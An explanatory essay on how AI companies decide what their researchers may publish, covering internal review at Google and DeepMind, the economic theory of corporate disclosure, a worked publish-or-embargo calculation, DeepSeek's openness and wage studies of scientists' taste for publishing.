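# Research Teams, Product Teams and the Right to Publish inside AI Companies

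## What research and product teams want, and how a paper gets approved

Companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI employ scientists to advance artificial intelligence and engineers to turn it into products, and many of their staff do some of both. Most of the scientists trained at universities, where careers depend on publishing papers. Their employers pay for the work and want to profit from it first. Competitors can read a published paper as soon as other scientists can, so each company has to decide which findings to publish, in what form and after how long a delay. These decisions also matter to outsiders, because the companies build many of the most capable AI systems and outsiders learn much of what they know about those systems from what the staff publish.

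### What each side wants

The research organisation is the part of a company where managers judge staff mainly on the new knowledge, methods or models they produce. Its projects take years, and some fail. Its audience is other researchers. It loses little by publishing except a head start on follow-up work, and its researchers worry more that another laboratory will publish the same idea first.

In the product organisation, managers judge staff mainly on what customers use and pay for. Teams plan for the next release or two, and publishing a method may lose the company the lead that attracted its customers. Economists use the word *spillover* for the benefit that rivals and others get from knowledge a company paid to produce. Product managers see spillovers as a loss to the company, but producing them is close to the main purpose of the job for researchers with a *taste for science*, meaning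 that they value choosing problems and publishing results for reasons other than pay.

In practice, companies mix research and product work. Spector, Norvig and Petrov (2012), in *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research*, counted a research project as a success if it had academic or commercial impact, and preferably both. Under that standard, the conflict between teams becomes a conflict over how each researcher spends the week.

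Research and product teams compete for staff and computing power, and they disagree about which problems to work on and what to disclose. The conflict over staff is the simplest, since a researcher who spends the spring repairing a product writes no paper that spring. The conflict over computing power has become the most heated. Compute allocation, the decision about how much of the company's computing power each team may use, determines who can run experiments at all. In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman* (2026), Brockman said of OpenAI, "The most intense internal conversations we have are about that allocation." Researchers run short even at Nvidia, which designs the chips. Goldman (2026), in *Even Nvidia’s own research teams can’t get enough GPUs*, reported that Bryan Catanzaro, who leads applied deep learning research there, asks the chief executive for more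 processors and hears that customers have already bought them. To argue for a share, Catanzaro describes his team's work as a matter of Nvidia's future and insists that it "isn't a science project".

Researchers in companies usually face pressure to choose shorter-term problems. In an interview for *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (Work, 2016), one machine-learning researcher said they were returning to a university because their employer had turned towards outside clients and its laboratory's research had become more short-term. But another interviewee found the pressure on research directions weaker in industry than in academia, where the next paper or grant application was always due.

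Disclosure is the only one of these disputes with a formal procedure, so it leaves the most documents. Decisions about computing resources can also prevent publication, without a reviewer having to refuse a paper. A team that loses its processors in January, for example, has no paper to submit in May.

### How a paper gets out

Publication review is the internal approval a paper needs before researchers can release it outside the company. Most of the public detail about it comes from Google, where disputes in 2020 and 2021 brought internal emails and policy pages into the press. To illustrate the order of events, suppose three researchers at a company that sells a chatbot find a way to compress the model so that each answer costs a fifth less to produce. They also notice that the compressed model more often repeats passages of its training text word for word, including some private ones.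 They want to submit both findings to a conference in six weeks.

The researchers' manager reads the draft first, and can ask for more experiments, tell the team to spend its time on other work, or decline to pass the draft on. Colleagues usually comment at this stage too. They can't veto a paper, but an objection from a respected colleague may well reach more senior managers. For some subjects, a check comes before the research begins. In December 2020, the Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin found that Google had added a "sensitive topics" review that year. Google asked researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included bias in Google's own services, China, the oil industry and several dozen other subjects.

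Lawyers review the paper next. They look for trade secrets, which lose their protection once published, and for anything the company might want to patent. European law generally denies a patent for an invention that its inventors have already made public, while American law gives them a year to file, so a patent lawyer may hold the compression paper until the company has applied. This usually delays publication rather than preventing it. The passage on private text is harder to clear, because an opposing lawyer could read it out in court.

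Google's staff fought over a paper by Google researchers and others, which showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. Clearing it took more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers, according to Dave and Dastin. Nicholas Carlini, one of its authors, later told hundreds of colleagues what company lawyers had required. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a Reuters report, lists the changes: the researchers had to replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", and remove references to Google technology and the words "breach" and "sensitive". Google replied that it had no objection to the subject and had corrected legal terms that the paper used inaccurately. That explanation fits "breach" and "sensitive", which have meanings in privacy law, but it doesn't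 seem to cover "concerns".

A product or strategy check follows, and it may keep the compression method itself from being published. Someone responsible for the product asks whether a competitor could use the technique, how soon, and whether the chatbot already depends on it. This reviewer may want the paper stopped, or may accept an embargo, a fixed delay between the completion or approval of a paper and its release. According to the Financial Times report excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had a six-month embargo by 2025 on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and its researchers often had to persuade several people that a paper should be published. Even reviewers who each reject few papers can together block many. If four must all agree, and each independently approves nine papers in ten, only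 about two in three get through. This is a rough estimate because real reviewers talk to one another and don't decide independently.

A senior research manager usually makes the final decision. The manager may approve the paper as it is, or on condition that the three authors report the saving without explaining how they achieved it, or that they drop the section on private text. The manager may also reject the paper or delay it. If the delay makes them miss the conference deadline, the next suitable one could be months away, and another laboratory may publish similar work first.

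Managers can also reverse an approval. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, had already submitted a paper on the risks of large language models when senior managers ordered its withdrawal. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* published her account and that of Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division. Dean wrote that the company required two weeks for review and had received one day's notice, and that a group from several departments later judged the paper below standard because it left out relevant research. Gebru wrote that she had alerted the policy and public relations staff before she began writing, had heard nothing of substance from them in two months, and could not find out who had written the criticism. Vice's *Google’s firing of an ethics researcher shows the limits* cites a letter in which the staff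 group Google Walkout for Real Change, which had taken Gebru's side, wrote that most approvals came right before the deadline and 41 per cent came after it. If that figure is right, Google did not normally enforce the two-week rule, and managers could choose when to invoke it.

Authors who fail to get approval can accept the decision, resign, or let the work appear without the company's name, as happened with Gebru's paper in January 2021. Outside academics also have some leverage, because conferences rely on volunteers to review submissions. VentureBeat's *Researchers are starting to refuse to review Google AI papers* (2020) reported that some volunteers had stopped reviewing Google's submissions.

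All of this is unusual. Dean said Google produced more than 1,000 research projects in a year, and Dave and Dastin found at least three papers on which reviewers had asked authors to avoid portraying Google's technology negatively. When Google revised the procedure in 2021, it introduced a risk questionnaire, and an executive told staff that most papers would need no extra vetting.

### Methods, results, weights and safety findings

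The compression paper contains several things that a company could release separately, and the interests in each differ.

The method, which explains how the work was done, earns researchers the most credit because others can build on it. For the same reason, publishing it does the most harm to the product organisation. This has happened to Google at least twice. MacKenzie (2025), in *The Future of Search*, recounts how two Google engineers published a paper in 2004 on MapReduce, their system for spreading one computation across thousands of cheap machines. Google kept the code private, but the description was enough for Doug Cutting, then at Yahoo, and Mike Cafarella to lead the building of a free equivalent, Hadoop, which much of the industry went on to use. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI,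 has said that its importance was clear to him the next day, but one Google employee who read the paper with co-workers thought it about as promising as several others. Whoever approved the paper probably had no idea how much publishing it would harm Google, and a reviewer today faces the same difficulty with the compression method.

A result reports what a system achieved without explaining how. "Our chatbot now costs a fifth less to run" is nearly an advertisement, so the product organisation may be glad to publish it. Researchers get less from it because nobody outside the company can check or extend the work. But even a bare result gives competitors some information. MacKenzie notes that Google's success at working on such a scale gave other firms confidence that they could do it too.

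Weights are the numerical values a model acquires in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Releasing the weights doesn't necessarily reveal how the company trained the model, but the company cannot take them back. Whether a release hurts the company depends on what it sells. A company that charges for access to its model gives away what it sells. Nvidia, by contrast, lets anyone download its Nemotron models because, as Goldman explains, they strengthen a community of developers tied to Nvidia's hardware and software.

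A safety finding, such as the discovery about private text, usually offers a rival little to copy, so keeping it secret needs a justification other than competition. Publishing it can expose the company to embarrassment, lawsuits or regulation, and sometimes attackers could exploit the flaw before anyone fixes it. These risks can tempt a company to release favourable findings more readily than unfavourable ones. An outsider who knows only that a company withheld a paper cannot tell which of these motives it had.

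### Separate laboratories and embedded researchers

Corporate research is much older than AI, and companies have long disagreed about where to put it. Some set up a separate laboratory with its own managers and budget, which passes finished ideas to the product staff. Others place researchers inside the teams that build and run products.

Bell Labs is the classic example of a separate research laboratory. The telephone company AT&T and its manufacturing arm set it up in 1925. Its staff invented the transistor in 1947, and Claude Shannon published his mathematical theory of information there in 1948. AT&T could be generous with its research because telephone subscribers paid for it through regulated charges, the company had little competition in its main business, and a 1956 antitrust settlement required it to license its existing patents anyway. Few AI companies are nearly as sheltered.

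Xerox opened its Palo Alto Research Center, PARC, in 1970, across the country from its headquarters. PARC's researchers built a personal computer with a mouse and on-screen windows years before Apple sold one. Apple and others made fortunes from the idea, and PARC became the standard example of a lab whose parent company failed to use its inventions. That reputation is a little unfair, since PARC also produced the laser printer, which made Xerox a great deal of money.

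Google designed its arrangement to reduce or abolish the handover from research to engineering. In the model that Spector and colleagues call "hybrid", a single team typically explores an idea, writes code fit for the live service from the start and then helps to run it. Google aimed to benefit users within a few years at most, and broke longer projects into measurable steps that might each have commercial value. The arrangement varied by project. MapReduce came from engineers solving their own problem, and Google Translate from a research group that went on to operate the product. Other researchers developed video fingerprinting for YouTube's engineers to adopt, or worked jointly with the advertising teams. YouTube's recommendation system moved in the opposite direction, from engineering groups to a research team that could give it more time.

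Google kept publishing under this model, and its papers rose from 13 in 2003 to 279 in 2011. The model's designers admitted that people so close to daily product work might miss new developments, that the arrangement probably favoured incremental research, and that critics thought Google published too little. But their account is an employer's description of its own system, and nearly all its examples are successes. It also omits a consequence for publication review. Researchers who work on live code write papers about it, so far more of what an embedded team learns is information competitors would want.

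Google also owned a separate laboratory, DeepMind, a London company it bought in 2014. Google left DeepMind largely independent until 2023, when it merged the laboratory with its internal group Google Brain. DeepMind has since become even less separate from the rest of Google. Nolan (2026) reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* that Demis Hassabis had stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become chairman, and that the executive now running the laboratory reports directly to Google's chief executive. Three DeepMind engineers, speaking anonymously, said the laboratory was losing some of its independence. A Google spokesperson said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

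### Why companies promised openness

Deep learning, the training of large neural networks, took off in 2012, and few people knew how to do it well. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, point out that researchers had little theory of why it worked and had written down few dependable rules, so companies had to hire the people who had the skill. They cite a count of 180 academics whom large firms recruited from North American universities between 2004 and 2018. Companies in other fields cut back their research over the same period.

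Companies offered academics high salaries and permission to publish. Publishing let them keep their standing among their peers and a way back to a university. In interviews with 12 machine-learning researchers in the summer of 2016, all those employed in industry still cared about publishing. They understood that companies allowed it in order to attract other researchers and to look advanced. A few said that corporate review slowed papers down but did not forbid them, and one worked for a company that paid staff a bonus for publishing. Secrecy hurt recruitment. Researchers criticised Apple for not publishing, and many took this as a sign that its research had not got far.

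Interviewees referred one another to the study, which did not treat them as a representative sample. Their remarks are evidence of what researchers believed about their employers' motives. But Spector and colleagues, who give the employers' side, similarly list the education of future hires among the benefits of publishing, along with feedback and collaborations.

DeepMind took the approach furthest. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years there, said the laboratory had asked its recruits to recreate an academic setting within industry (Smith, 2023, *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*). He said that after the merger, people from that background could conclude that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority", though he thought the change was right. Researchers still have some bargaining power. *AI's rebellion phase* (Fried and Mills, 2026) describes a small group of sought-after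 scientists at OpenAI and other leading companies who openly challenge their executives.

### Kinds of evidence

Every kind of evidence about this conflict has limits. Economic models can explain why a company might let its scientists publish, but only for people with the preferences the economist has assumed. Wage studies and surveys can estimate what the freedom to publish is worth in pay, although researchers who choose open laboratories may differ from others in ability as well as in taste. Counts of papers leave out whatever a company held back, and a fall in the count may mean only that it started fewer projects. Records of staff movement show that people left but not why, and the DeepMind employees who spoke to Nolan blamed a combination of rivals' money, frustration at falling behind and the lure of shares in companies about to go public. Contracts and written policies set out what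 a company permits, but practice may differ, as Google's two-week rule shows. Press reports and leaked emails are the closest evidence of actual decisions, but they depend on the people willing to talk, who are often anonymous and aggrieved, and on companies with their own reasons to deny what those people describe.

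## Economic theory of why companies let scientists publish

The standard economic argument about research, which Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow set out around 1960, is that companies do less research than society would want because spillovers leave them with only part of the value of their discoveries. By this argument, a company that does pay for research should keep the results to itself. Many companies publish anyway, and economists have offered several explanations. Scientists may accept lower pay in exchange for publishing, papers may attract recruits and customers, and a company that takes part in open science may find it easier to follow what universities discover. But the decision about publishing comes late in a project, after someone has decided what the scientist works on.

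### Who chooses the direction of research

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) models a line of research as a chain of stages that must all succeed to yield a product worth V. At each stage a scientist can follow a practical strategy, which succeeds with probability p, or an alternative that may be more fun or more prestigious but does nothing to advance the chain. The scientist prefers the practical strategy with probability α. A scientist who has to follow the less attractive strategy suffers a disutility, z, and wants pay to make up for it.

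A university promises to let scientists choose their work, so it can hire them at a base wage, w, but it gets practical work only a fraction α of the time. A company can't credibly promise this, because its owner will want the most profitable work done once the scientist has arrived. The owner can insist on it by, for example, buying only the equipment that work needs. Scientists expect this and ask for w + (1 − α)z.

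At the last stage, the company's expected payoff is pV − w − (1 − α)z, and the university's is αpV − w. The company does better when the expected value of success, pV, exceeds z, the scientist's dislike of being told what to do. This condition is harder to meet at earlier stages, where success earns only the chance to attempt the next stage, which is worth less than V. Scientists should therefore have freedom early in a line of research and direction late, never the reverse.

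Aghion and colleagues give the example of a drug that will be worth $10 billion after ten stages of research. At the tenth stage, salaries hardly matter and the owner wants every scientist on the task. At the first stage, if the chance of completing the other nine is one in a thousand, success is worth about $10 million, and it matters a good deal whether a scientist costs $100,000 or $200,000 a year. The alternative strategy may also occasionally open up new lines of research. A company in the model ignores these because they are too far from the market to cover the salaries they would require.

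Real companies are less strict than this. Aghion and colleagues mention 3M and Google, which let some employees spend a day a week on their own interests. They explain this by assuming that a manager must spend effort to learn which strategy is the practical one. That effort is hardly worth making while a product is far off, so scientists get their way by default. As the product gets closer, the manager interferes more, and scientists' pay has to rise to compensate. Sid Jayakumar's account of DeepMind before and after its merger roughly fits this pattern.

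The evidence for the model is modest. Scott Stern's study of job offers to biologists supports the wage premium, which it put at roughly 20 to 30 per cent of salary. For the claim that companies stick to narrow lines, Aghion and colleagues cite a study of 49 firms backed by venture capital, only one of which changed its core business, but they admit that this is hardly a sharp test. A more important limit here is that the model assumes that universities publish and that companies own their ideas exclusively, so it can explain why a company might let researchers choose their problems but not why it would let them publish their results.

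### Bargaining over disclosure

*Contracting Over the Disclosure of Scientific Knowledge* (Gans, Murray and Stern, 2013) explains disclosure as the outcome of a bargain between one scientist and one company. Before a project starts, they negotiate pay, how much to publish and whether to take out a patent. The scientist's payoff is the wage plus bd, where d is the amount published and b is the value of the recognition from each unit of publication. The company earns a monopoly profit, Π, if no rival enters the market and a much smaller profit, π, if one does. Publication raises F, the probability that a rival enters.

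The company and the scientist can use the wage to divide their joint gain, so both have an interest in choosing the level of disclosure that maximises that gain, bd − F(Π − π). They add disclosure until one more unit would reduce the company's expected profit by as much as the scientist values the extra recognition.

In a hypothetical example, full publication is worth $20,000 to the scientist but raises the chance that a rival enters the market by five percentage points. A rival's entry would cost the company $1 million, so the expected cost of publishing is $50,000, and the company and scientist keep the result secret. If the company has a patent that blocks four out of five imitators, publishing raises the risk by only one percentage point. The expected cost falls to $10,000, and publishing leaves the two better off by a combined $10,000. If they bargain as equals, the scientist accepts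 $15,000 less in pay and each gains $5,000.

The example shows why Gans and colleagues concluded, against the usual view, that stronger patents are likely to make companies more open. A patent application also has to reveal how the invention works, so rivals may learn little more from a paper on the same work. This would explain why publication is most common in industries with strong patents, such as pharmaceuticals. If companies allowed it only to save on wages, it should be most common where patents are weak and there is less to protect. Gans and colleagues also point to Human Genome Sciences, which published 52 research articles in 1999 but fewer than 40 a year from 2001 to 2004, after the American government had tightened the requirements for gene patents and cast doubt on their strength. One company's record is weak evidence, particularly as its patent filings rose over the same years.

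Patents seem unlikely to make AI companies more open. Companies run training methods inside their own data centres, and the methods leave few traces in the finished product, so a patent owner would struggle to show that a competitor had copied one. If patents protect little, the model predicts that companies will publish only where researchers care a great deal about publishing or where rivals could do little with the paper.

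In an extension of the model, scientists also want citations, which require later scientists to publish too. The same conditions can sometimes support two outcomes, because publishing is worthwhile if everyone expects others to continue but may not be if everyone expects them to stop. A large AI laboratory that stops publishing may therefore make publishing less attractive at other laboratories, although universities should soften the effect because they will keep citing whatever is published. The extension also weakens the conclusion about patents. A patent holder can charge later researchers for a licence, but a paper helps those researchers work around the patent, so patents and papers may work against each other over a longer period.

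The timing of the bargain is the least realistic part of the model. The scientist and the company agree in advance on whether the scientist can publish, while the wage is still negotiable. In practice, publication review happens after the work is done and the wage is already set, so a researcher who dislikes the decision has little to bargain with except the threat to leave.

### The company's own use of its science, and its rivals'

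Gans and colleagues leave aside the use a company makes of its own research. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) focuses on it. In the paper's model, research lowers a company's cost of developing new products, but some of the knowledge reaches a competitor and lowers the competitor's costs too. The company adds research until the saving from a little more no longer covers the cost of that research plus the profit lost to a better-informed competitor. Research should therefore be worth more to a company that uses its own science, and less to one whose rivals use it. Rivals' use has a less certain effect on how much research the company does, because a stronger competitor might also push the company to innovate more.

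To measure this, Arora and colleagues collected about 800,000 papers that American listed companies published between 1980 and 2015, and traced which patents cited them. In a 2020 draft under the same title, they reported that among companies with at least one cited paper, the company's own patents cited its science 3.9 times in an average year and other companies' patents cited it 8.6 times. When they weighted the outside citations by how closely the two companies competed, the 8.6 fell to 3.1, which suggests that much of the knowledge that leaves a company goes to firms that do it no harm.

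Companies published more when their own patents had drawn on their earlier papers, and less when rivals' patents had. Stock market valuations of their science followed the same pattern. A boom in a field could hide the effect of rivals' patents by raising both a company's research and its rivals' patenting. In their draft, Arora and colleagues therefore used differences in tax credits for research and development, which change how much rivals patent for reasons unrelated to the science. By those estimates, about 0.64 of a citation from a company's own patents offset one citation from a rival's. They don't claim that the associations are causal.

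This is hard to apply to AI companies because the study measures research by papers, and its model assumes that research gets out. Under that assumption, a company can protect itself only by doing less research. The published article concludes that companies more sensitive to rivals' use of their science will probably cut its share of their research and development spending. That share was only a fifth for American businesses in 2018, according to the American Economic Association's *The risk of research*. An AI company can instead do as much research as before and publish less of it, as Google DeepMind has done with its embargo. Counting papers would not distinguish this from a cut in research.

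### What outsiders give back

All these models treat the spread of knowledge as harmful to the company, though recognition or patents may offset the harm. Shvadron (2025), in *Bread Upon the Waters*, asked whether outsiders improve some of that knowledge in ways the company can then use. In 1986 two researchers at IBM discovered a material that conducts electricity without resistance at unusually high temperatures. Scientists outside IBM cited their paper 6,166 times. Sixteen IBM patents, which Shvadron values at $146 million, cited the paper itself. Another 563 IBM patents, worth about $1.9 billion, cited the outside work that followed from it.

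IBM's discovery was exceptional, but companies often use outside research that builds on their own papers. Of the papers that American listed companies published up to 2000, about 7 per cent were cited in the publishing company's own patents. For another 33 per cent, the company's patents cited outside research that had built on the paper itself or on other work that had built on it.

These figures don't show that the outside work had any effect, since a promising discovery would attract both academics and further spending by the company. Shvadron needed something that drew attention to a paper without affecting its quality, and used the papers printed next to it. Publishers generally put accepted papers into issues in the order they arrived. Before reading moved online, a scientist who picked up an issue to read a famous author might also notice the neighbouring paper. Shvadron compared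 company papers in the same journal and year that had more or less prominent neighbours, using about 164,500 observations from 1,522 companies between 1990 and 2012.

Papers with prominent neighbours attracted more follow-on research, and the companies behind them seem to have benefited. A doubling of follow-on research raised the chance that the company's authors published again from about 50 to 59 per cent, and the chance that they obtained a patent for the company, filed at least five years later, from about 30 to 37 per cent. Companies also hired more scientists in related fields. Their authors were more likely to stay, contrary to the common worry that publishing mainly advertises staff to other employers. But Shvadron counted authors as staying only if they were still publishing ten years later, so those who stayed but stopped writing papers count as departures.

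Outside interest increased both the number of later patents that cited the follow-on research and the number that did not. Shvadron explains the second increase by arguing that managers often can't judge their own scientists' work, and take attention from outsiders as a sign that it deserves more money. The gains were larger for companies that held related patents and in fields where few others were working. But companies don't always gain. In one of Shvadron's case studies, Bell Labs discovered how to control liquids on very finely structured surfaces. Academics found quite different uses for the idea, and other organisations patented those uses while Bell Labs apparently did nothing with them.

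The direction of these effects is easier to believe than their size. The estimate for further publishing is about fifteen times as large as the plain correlation in the same data. Shvadron suggests that readers who come across a paper by accident tend to work in distant fields and make unusually valuable use of it. That is possible, but the result would then apply to a special kind of reader. Every paper in the sample was published, so the study can't show what the companies would have earned by not publishing. Some public science also doesn't help companies. Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2023) found in *The Effect of Public Science on Corporate R&D* that companies responded little or not at all to advances in abstract knowledge, and that university inventions replaced their own.

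Timing is a further problem for AI. A company's patents cited its own papers after three and a half years on average, and the first round of follow-on research after about eight. That is a long wait for a product manager who plans one or two releases ahead. Shvadron's main analysis also excludes conference papers, the main way AI researchers publish. But outsiders can test a new AI method within weeks, so the benefits may well come back much faster than they did from superconductors.

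### Publish now, later or never

A small calculation brings these costs and benefits together. Take the researchers who found a way to make each of a chatbot's answers a fifth cheaper. Suppose that the value to the company of publishing the method after d months is

a × min(T, d + c) + R(d).

Here a is what the company gains each month from being the only one with the method, T is the number of months until rivals would find it for themselves, and c is the number of months they need to copy it from a paper. The advantage ends when rivals discover the method or copy it, whichever comes first. R(d) is the paper's value for hiring and reputation, which falls with the delay d because somebody else may publish first. Let c be 3, and let R be 40 for a paper published at once, 25 after six months and 0 if it never appears. In the table, the first number in each sum is R and the second is the advantage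 over rivals.

| | Publish at once | Six-month embargo | Never publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10, T = 9 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 25 + 90 = 115 | 0 + 90 = 90 |
| a = 10, T = 24 | 40 + 30 = 70 | 25 + 90 = 115 | 0 + 240 = 240 |
| a = 1, T = 9 | 40 + 3 = 43 | 25 + 9 = 34 | 0 + 9 = 9 |

The embargo is the best option in the top row because it doesn't shorten the company's lead. Rivals would have the method by the ninth month anyway, and with the embargo they would still need nine months, six waiting for publication and three copying the method. If rivals need two years, secrecy is worth more than twice as much as the embargo. If the method gives only a slight advantage, the company should publish at once to gain the reputation.

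Nobody knows T in advance, which tends to favour secrecy. If a is 10, a company that keeps the method secret loses 25 compared with the embargo if T turns out to be nine months, but gains 125 if it turns out to be 24. Secrecy is therefore the better bet when the chance of the longer period is above one in six. Secrecy also lets the company decide to publish later, whereas it cannot undo publication.

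The two organisations would disagree even if they accepted every number in the table. Suppose the research organisation gets the benefit R and the product organisation gets the advantage over rivals. The research organisation then prefers to publish at once in all three rows, because R doesn't depend on a or T. The product organisation never prefers to publish at once. In the top row, the embargo and secrecy both give it 90, so it has no reason to spend effort approving a paper later, and the company may lose the 25 the paper would have brought. In the bottom row, it still gains 6 from a delay, while the research organisation loses 15.

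They are unlikely to accept every number, though, because product managers know most about a, researchers know most about T, and each side has a reason to skew its estimate.

In the bargaining model, the company would compensate the researchers for the delay. In the top row, 15 would be enough for an embargo that leaves the company as a whole 45 better off. In a real company, the compensation could be a bonus, extra computing time or a promotion for unpublished work. But according to a former employee whom Shvadron cites, Google's criteria for promoting researchers were for some time linked to outside recognition of their work. Under a rule like that, a researcher whose paper is held back may lose the promotion as well as the credit. The example also divides the two groups' interests more sharply than real life does, since product teams benefit from good recruits too, and researchers who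 own shares in the company have some interest in its lead.

### DeepSeek as a test

DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of a hedge fund, competes with OpenAI and Google but has published a great deal. In January 2025 it released R1, a model that works through problems in steps before answering. It let anyone download the weights and described in a paper how it had trained the model. OpenAI had released a comparable model four months earlier but did not disclose its training method.

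The bottom row of the table fits this fairly well. DeepSeek charged its customers very little, so a month's lead probably earned it little. Other laboratories were close behind, and Moonshot, another Chinese company, described a similar method within days. DeepSeek was also young and had few admirers abroad, so it had a lot of reputation to gain. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, had made much the same argument in a 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy gives only a temporary lead, that the company loses little by publishing, and that engineers find it rewarding when others follow their work.

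The test is easy to pass, however, because anyone can choose values for a, T and R afterwards that make the decision look right. What DeepSeek chose to release is more informative. It did not publish R1's training data, which might be worth more to rivals than the method, although legal caution would explain that equally well. In February 2025 it published some of the software it used to train and run its models cheaply. Low cost was its main attraction to customers, so the value of a should have been high, and the simple theory would have predicted secrecy. Perhaps DeepSeek expected rivals to catch up quickly anyway, or expected outside programmers to improve the software, which would be follow-on research of the kind Shvadron describes. A better test would follow the company over time. If its sales grew a great deal and it kept publishing as quickly and fully as before, that would be evidence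 against the theory.

### Leaks, departures and safety

In the worked example, a secret lasts until rivals make the discovery themselves. Real secrets also get out through careless staff, suppliers and break-ins, and competitors learn something by testing the product. If the company in the middle row faces a one-in-ten chance each month that its method leaks, the expected value of secrecy drops from 240 to about 92, which is only slightly more than the embargo's value of about 86.

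Staff who leave take knowledge with them, and they may leave because the company decided to keep their work secret. If one of the three authors resigned over that decision and rebuilt the method at a competitor by the sixth month, secrecy would be worth only 60, less than publishing at once. The models of bargaining and spillovers don't account for this, since the scientist in the bargaining model signs up for one project and the spillover model has no individual scientists. Shvadron's result on staying suggests that publication may help a company keep people, but it concerns the attention that published papers received, not what happens when an employer refuses permission to publish.

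None of the models deals with safety. For the three researchers' other finding, that the compressed chatbot repeats more private text, a is close to zero, so under the formula the company should publish at once for whatever reputation the paper brings. Google's dispute over a paper on the same subject shows that a company may be far less willing. The formula lacks a term for lawsuits and embarrassment, which can outweigh R when a company's own product is at fault. It also leaves out the benefit to the people whose private text the chatbot repeats, which the company has no commercial reason to count because it earns nothing from it. Because the formula omits effects on outsiders, the company should also immediately publish a technique that mainly helps attackers, if the technique gives it no commercial lead and would bring its researchers a good deal of fame.

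## Wage studies and surveys of what scientists give up to publish

In the bargaining model, a scientist who values recognition accepts lower pay in return for permission to publish. Economists have tried to measure this difference in pay by comparing the salaries that employers offer with and without that permission, and by asking scientists how much extra they would want for giving it up. The best-known measurements used data on biologists and other scientists from before AI salaries rose sharply.

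### Several offers to the same biologist

A simple comparison of salaries can mislead, because able scientists tend to get both better pay and more freedom. Suppose one biologist could earn $100,000 at a company that forbids publishing or $80,000 at one that allows it, while an abler colleague could earn $150,000 or $120,000. If the first chooses the company that forbids publishing and the second chooses the one that allows it, their salaries are $100,000 and $120,000. Publishing then seems to raise pay by a fifth, even though each scientist's offer from the company that allows it was a fifth lower.

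Scott Stern avoided this problem in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) by comparing the offers each person received, since a candidate's ability is the same whichever employer makes the offer. Williams (2015) describes the survey in *Scientific workforce*, a set of lecture notes for economics students at MIT. The respondents were biologists at leading universities and medical centres finishing their first postdoctoral fellowship, the temporary research job that often follows a doctorate. Sixty-six of them had more than one final offer, for a total of 164 offers. For each offer, Stern recorded the starting salary, whether the employer let researchers publish, how strongly it encouraged them to, and whether they could continue their postdoctoral projects.

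Before making this adjustment, Stern found a slight positive link between salary and publishing, too small to distinguish from chance. Afterwards the link was negative, and science-oriented employers offered about 17 per cent less (an estimate of −0.19 in the logarithm of salary). The result was similar when Stern left out university jobs, so it isn't just the gap between professors' pay and company pay.

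Differences between people can account for much of the wage gap between academia and industry. *How much does it cost to be a scientist?* (2016) found that adjusting for personal characteristics and for how people sort themselves between the two sectors reduced the gap from 28 to 13 per cent.

The offers that Stern's candidates accepted looked much like the ones they turned down, which suggests that the low offers weren't just half-hearted ones. The method can't fully remove other differences between the jobs, though. If companies that let staff publish also tend to offer more security or more pleasant colleagues, part of the wage discount reflects those benefits rather than the right to publish.

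The discount is also a net figure. In Stern's model, as Williams sets it out, a company that takes part in open science may get more out of its researchers, who can then bargain for a share of the gain. If that share raises their pay by 5 per cent and the measured discount is still 20 per cent, they are giving up about 25 per cent for the freedom to publish. The wage gap could therefore understate their taste for science.

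### What doctoral candidates said they would want

Sauermann and Roach (2014), in *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, surveyed more than 1,900 doctoral candidates in science and engineering about to enter the job market. They described the question in an earlier abstract, *The Price of Silence*, based on 1,400 life scientists. Each respondent gave the lowest salary at which they would take an industry research job at companies that differed only in how much they let staff publish. Someone who would accept $90,000 with publishing and $99,000 without it would need 10 per cent more pay to give up publishing.

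Some candidates would refuse almost any salary if it meant giving up publishing, but more than a third of those most likely to look for research jobs in industry would give it up without extra pay. Some of the life scientists even seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

The price was higher among people who cared about recognition from their peers or about contributing to society, and lower among those who cared more about money. Candidates who rated their own ability highly, or who had trained at top universities, asked for the most. But they expected higher salaries whether or not they could publish, so they weren't cheap to hire even for a company that let them. In a working-paper version, *Not All Scientists pay to be Scientists* (2011), the same economists concluded that many applicants would not accept a pay cut for permission to publish, and that an open company might have to pay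 its staff extra to write papers.

People who care less about publishing seem to choose industry. Roach and Sauermann (2010), in *A taste for science?*, found that doctoral students who preferred industry had a weaker taste for science than those who wanted academic careers, cared more about salary and access to resources, and were more interested in work closer to a finished product.

Researchers can use a survey like this to ask about jobs that nobody has offered, so it can reveal the whole range of preferences. But respondents don't actually give anything up, because their answers are hypothetical. A doctoral candidate who has never had an employer block a paper may not know how much it would bother them.

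### How both findings can hold

The two studies sampled different people, so their findings need not conflict, even though their titles sound contradictory. Stern's biologists had stayed in academic research at leading institutions after their doctorates and had several employers competing for them. Sauermann and Roach's findings suggest that roughly this group would ask for the most extra pay to give up publishing. The doctoral candidates were a broader group, and many of them already wanted to leave academic science.

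The studies also measured different things. Stern measured a gap between offers, which depends on how many closed jobs employers need to fill as well as on what scientists want. Among ten equally able scientists, three might give up publishing for nothing, six might want 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 and 50 per cent more pay, and one might refuse any sum. Companies with three closed jobs could fill them with the three who don't mind and pay no premium. With seven jobs, they would have to attract the scientist who wants 20 per cent, and if they couldn't tell which applicants would accept less, they would have to offer everyone that premium. An economist comparing offers would find a discount like Stern's, while a survey of the same ten people would find that three don't mind giving up publishing.

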